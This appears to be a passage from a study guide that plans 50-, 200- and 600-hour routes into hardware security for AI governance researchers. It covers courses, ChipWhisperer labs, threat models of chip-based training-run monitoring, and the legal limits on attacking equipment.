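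pwn.college gives no hours for its beginner material, but a rough estimate is possible. Arizona State University (2026) tells students on its introductory course to expect at least 135 hours, and pwn.college's *pwn.dojos* lists 584 challenges for that course. That is about 14 minutes each. At the same rate, the 386 challenges in the four beginner sections would take about 90 hours. The true figure could easily be half or double that, because some challenges take far longer than others.

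| Route | Hours | Price | What the learner needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson's book, eight chapters | 9–10 | Free | Nothing |
| Google book club, 2023 | 22–33 | Free | About three years of engineering |
| Stanford cryptography course | 20 (some learners: 50–90) | Included in a Coursera subscription | Some probability and number theory |
| Graz: how to spot side channels | 10 | Free | Nothing |
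| Graz: power analysis and other attacks | 10 | Free | The course above, or similar |
| Labs on a ChipWhisperer board | No estimate | $60 or more for the board | Basic Python |
| pwn.college beginner sections | About 90 | Free | Nothing |
| Arizona State introductory course | At least 135 | Free on pwn.college | Nothing stated (it includes much of the beginner material) |
| MIT secure hardware course | About 170 | Free labs, but most need a Linux server | C and computer architecture |

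MIT's figure assumes 14 weeks, with three hours of class and nine hours of other work in each.

The cheapest ChipWhisperer board, the Nano, costs $60 according to ChipWhisperer's *Starter Kits*. It is enough for the introductory power-analysis labs and can inject simple voltage faults, but its maker, NewAE Technology, says it can't inject faults through the clock. The Lite can, and costs $368 to $481. NewAE's *ChipWhisperer-Husky* describes a $640 model that can also record continuously, which helps with attacks on public-key methods, including the signatures that chips use for attestation. A beginner would do best to buy the Nano first and upgrade only if a project requires it.

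### Three plans

Each plan includes the one before it, so a learner can stop at 50 or 200 hours without having wasted any work.

| Activity | 50 hours | 200 hours | 600 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook cases | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Cryptography | 18 | 30 | 30 |
| Written analyses of proposals | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| Programming and Linux | – | 30 | 30 |
| Short side-channel courses | – | 20 | 20 |
| Hardware labs | – | 50 | 50 |
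| One full course | – | – | 170 |
| Project with a specialist's review | – | – | 130 |
| Margin for overruns | 8 | 34 | 134 |

**50 hours.** The learner reads Anderson's eight chapters, because the cases show how people cheat real measuring systems, and then studies the cryptography minimum. Boneh's Coursera course is popular but a poor choice here. Five of its six weeks are mainly about encryption and key exchange, signatures aren't in its outline, and zero-knowledge proofs are in a second course that Coursera doesn't list. The 18 hours are better spent on hash trees, the signature game, sampling, and what a zero-knowledge proof establishes.

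The remaining work is to analyse two published proposals. 80,000 Hours recommends two suitable ones: *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Shavit's paper on monitoring training runs. The learner should write the first analysis straight after Anderson's book. The analyses are the most useful part of the plan, and if both come last, an overrun in cryptography will probably leave no time for them.

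Each analysis should produce a one-page threat model. For Shavit's scheme, it might begin like this:

- **Claim:** the hashes that the chips record match the training run that the developer declared.
- **Attacker:** the chips' owner, who has them in its own building for years.
- **Main assumption:** the owner can't switch off or falsify the recording.
- **Cost of breaking it:** unknown. Ask a hardware specialist about this model of chip.
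- **What still holds:** hashes that inspectors collected before the attack, and any evidence from outside the chips.
- **Not covered:** chips that the inspectors don't know about.

The learner should stop studying and ask a specialist when the conclusion depends on one missing piece of information, as it does here, and a couple of hours of searching hasn't found it. They should also ask one before an official relies on the analysis, however complete it looks.

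This plan includes no practical work on hardware. Someone who finishes it should be able to tell when a proposal depends on a secret key, but will have little idea how hard the key would be to steal.

**The 200-hour plan** mainly adds hardware labs. The learner takes the two short courses from Graz, then works through the power-analysis and voltage-fault labs on the ChipWhisperer-Nano. ChipWhisperer's *Overview* recommends treating the free lab notebooks as homework, since most require learners to work some things out for themselves. The 50-hour figure is a guess. The plan also leaves time for two more proposals and some Cryptopals or CryptoHack exercises.

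The product is a lab record that includes the failures and shows how many traces it took to recover the key, how many attempts it took to cause a fault, and how long it took to find the right settings. A final page should list which of these numbers might also apply to a data-centre chip and explain why the others wouldn't.

A learner can copy the attack from a solution notebook, so the record doesn't prove much by itself. Arizona State University addresses this by giving students 90 minutes to solve three randomly chosen challenges again, without notes or AI, while recording themselves explaining their reasoning. Students who struggle still get full credit if they explain what they are trying and eventually get the flag. Someone studying alone can do the same with three of their own labs and send the recording to a friend who knows the subject.

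The learner should see a specialist once they can explain why an attack works on the board and want to know whether it would work on an AI accelerator, because they can't find that out by spending another 50 hours with the board.

This plan leaves out attacks on caches and TEEs, clock faults, and almost everything about tamper-resistant enclosures. It also gives no practice in designing a defence.

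With **600 hours**, the learner adds a full course and a small project. MIT's course is the best choice for someone who meets its prerequisites, because it covers how processors leak data. Arizona State's introductory course is the better choice for anyone else. It covers less hardware but includes cryptography, reverse engineering and network traffic interception.

The project should have one narrow question that the learner can answer with equipment they own. For example, they could measure how many more traces it takes to recover a key from a training board after adding one published defence, and check whether the increase matches the theory. Someone who prefers teaching could instead build a set of four to ten challenges with explanations, an option Arizona State gives its honours students. A set about replayed reports, predictable samples and repeated random numbers would be useful to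 other governance researchers.

The learner produces a short report that includes a specialist's comments and the learner's corrections. The specialist should see both the plan and the finished report, because an hour of advice before the work starts can prevent weeks of measuring the wrong thing. 80,000 Hours suggests that hardware experts advise governance researchers alongside their normal jobs, and MIRI invites people new to its field to get in touch. Neither promises a review, so the learner should find a reviewer before starting and offer to pay for longer work.

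If the specialist finds errors in the learner's reasoning, more study will help. If the specialist mostly adds facts known only to people who work on such chips, the learner has probably reached the limit of studying alone and should work with a specialist from then on.

Even this plan doesn't make the learner a hardware specialist. They will not have attacked an accelerator or a tamper-resistant enclosure, and should not try to estimate, without expert help, what attacking either would cost.

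### Where to start

**A policy analyst who doesn't program** should start with Anderson's chapters on opponents, economics and metering, which need no technical background. They can work through the cryptography on paper with small numbers and do the sampling calculation in a spreadsheet. If the cryptography goes badly, iMooX's *Side-Channel Security* course is a good break from it. The course has no formal prerequisites and teaches people to spot side channels in everyday situations.

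Such an analyst should learn Linux and basic Python before buying a board. pwn.college's beginner section on Linux has 128 challenges, which would take about 30 hours at the rate above. That makes the programming time in the 200-hour plan tight, so the analyst will have to use some of the margin for Python. The 600-hour plan makes sense only for somebody who wants to change jobs. An analyst who doesn't would probably get more from writing further analyses and discussing them with specialists.

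**A machine learning engineer** can start with cryptography and write the sampling simulation in the first week. They may mistake cheating for random error, because most machine learning tests don't have an opponent. They should read Anderson's metering chapter early and try to cheat in their own simulation. In the 200-hour plan, they can skip the programming and spend those 30 hours on MIT's website-fingerprinting lab, which uses a familiar kind of classifier and shows how it can mislead. They will probably need to learn C and some computer architecture before taking the full MIT course.

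**An electrical engineer new to policy** should start by reading the two proposals and drafting a threat model for each. The engineer will quickly see problems with the hardware but may not ask who inspects it or what happens after a violation. Anderson's chapters on nuclear command and on seals deal with both questions. MIRI's reading lists are also worthwhile for this reader, but they take a couple of dozen hours, about half of the shortest plan. The labs will probably take less time than planned, leaving hours for the University of Texas readings on TEEs. For the 600-hour project, the engineer should have a second reviewer who knows treaties or export controls.

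### Working without a teaching assistant

MIT's staff offered five office hours a week in spring 2026, and Arizona State's introductory course has 11 undergraduate assistants. Someone studying alone has to find other help or allow extra time, so the 600-hour plan includes a large margin of 134 hours. If the MIT course takes 50% longer without staff, the extra time uses 85 of those hours.

AI tools can replace some of the help, but MIT warns that they may be inaccurate on many of its labs, because the exercises are tuned to particular machines. People can also help. Nelson and colleagues report that questions on pwn.college's chat server often get answers within minutes, and that the most helpful person in nearly every term they tracked was an outside volunteer. ChipWhisperer has a forum, and the Graz instructors answer questions about their courses. Learners will usually get better help if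 they explain what they expected and what happened instead of asking for the next step.

It also helps to set a time limit for each exercise. *Teaching Erlang through the Internet* (2018) describes two online programming courses advertised as taking about five hours a week, though most people seem to have spent much longer. Learners on the first course didn't mind, because they felt they were always working on the right thing. The second course had more open-ended exercises, and some people tried things aimlessly. One wished for a warning not to spend more than five hours on an exercise. Five hours is a sensible limit for a lab too, after which the learner should ask for help or move on. A project is even more open-ended, so it needs a date for replacing the original question with a smaller one.

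### What a learner may attack

A learner should attack only equipment that they own or have permission to test. MIT warns its students that attacking other people's computers without permission may be illegal. The learner's own training board or home computer is fine, as is a website that invites people to practise on it. The learner needs the provider's permission to test a rented server, and the employer's permission to test a work machine.

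American copyright law restricts bypassing the technical locks on software, which could include a chip's secure boot, even on a device you own. The 2024 rule exempts good-faith security research, according to the legal news site Mondaq. An earlier version of the exemption, quoted in TLPC's *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption*, requires a lawfully acquired device or the owner's authorisation, and the research must not break any other law. The US Justice Department has also said that it won't prosecute good-faith researchers under the main American hacking law, but ITPro's *Ethical hackers handed lifeline in controversial US cyber crime review* notes that there was no concrete guidance on which research counts.

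Learners elsewhere may have less protection. Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* bans unauthorised access, and campaigners say it puts legitimate researchers at legal risk. The Record reported that the government added reform to its legislative agenda in May 2026, but Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, told the publication that the proposal was "much narrower" than the legal defence researchers had hoped for. In Germany, the Gesellschaft für Informatik's *Zeit zu handeln* called in August 2026 for changes to computer crime law and better treatment of volunteer researchers.

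None of this should stop anybody from doing the labs in these plans. The risk rises when an exercise reaches somebody else's system. A learner who extracts an attestation key from their own chip shouldn't use it to send a false report to a company's server, and one who finds a flaw in a commercial product should get legal advice before publishing it. Publishing exercise solutions is less serious, but pwn.college asks people not to do it because universities use the challenges for grading. Learners who want to show their work should publish their threat models instead.
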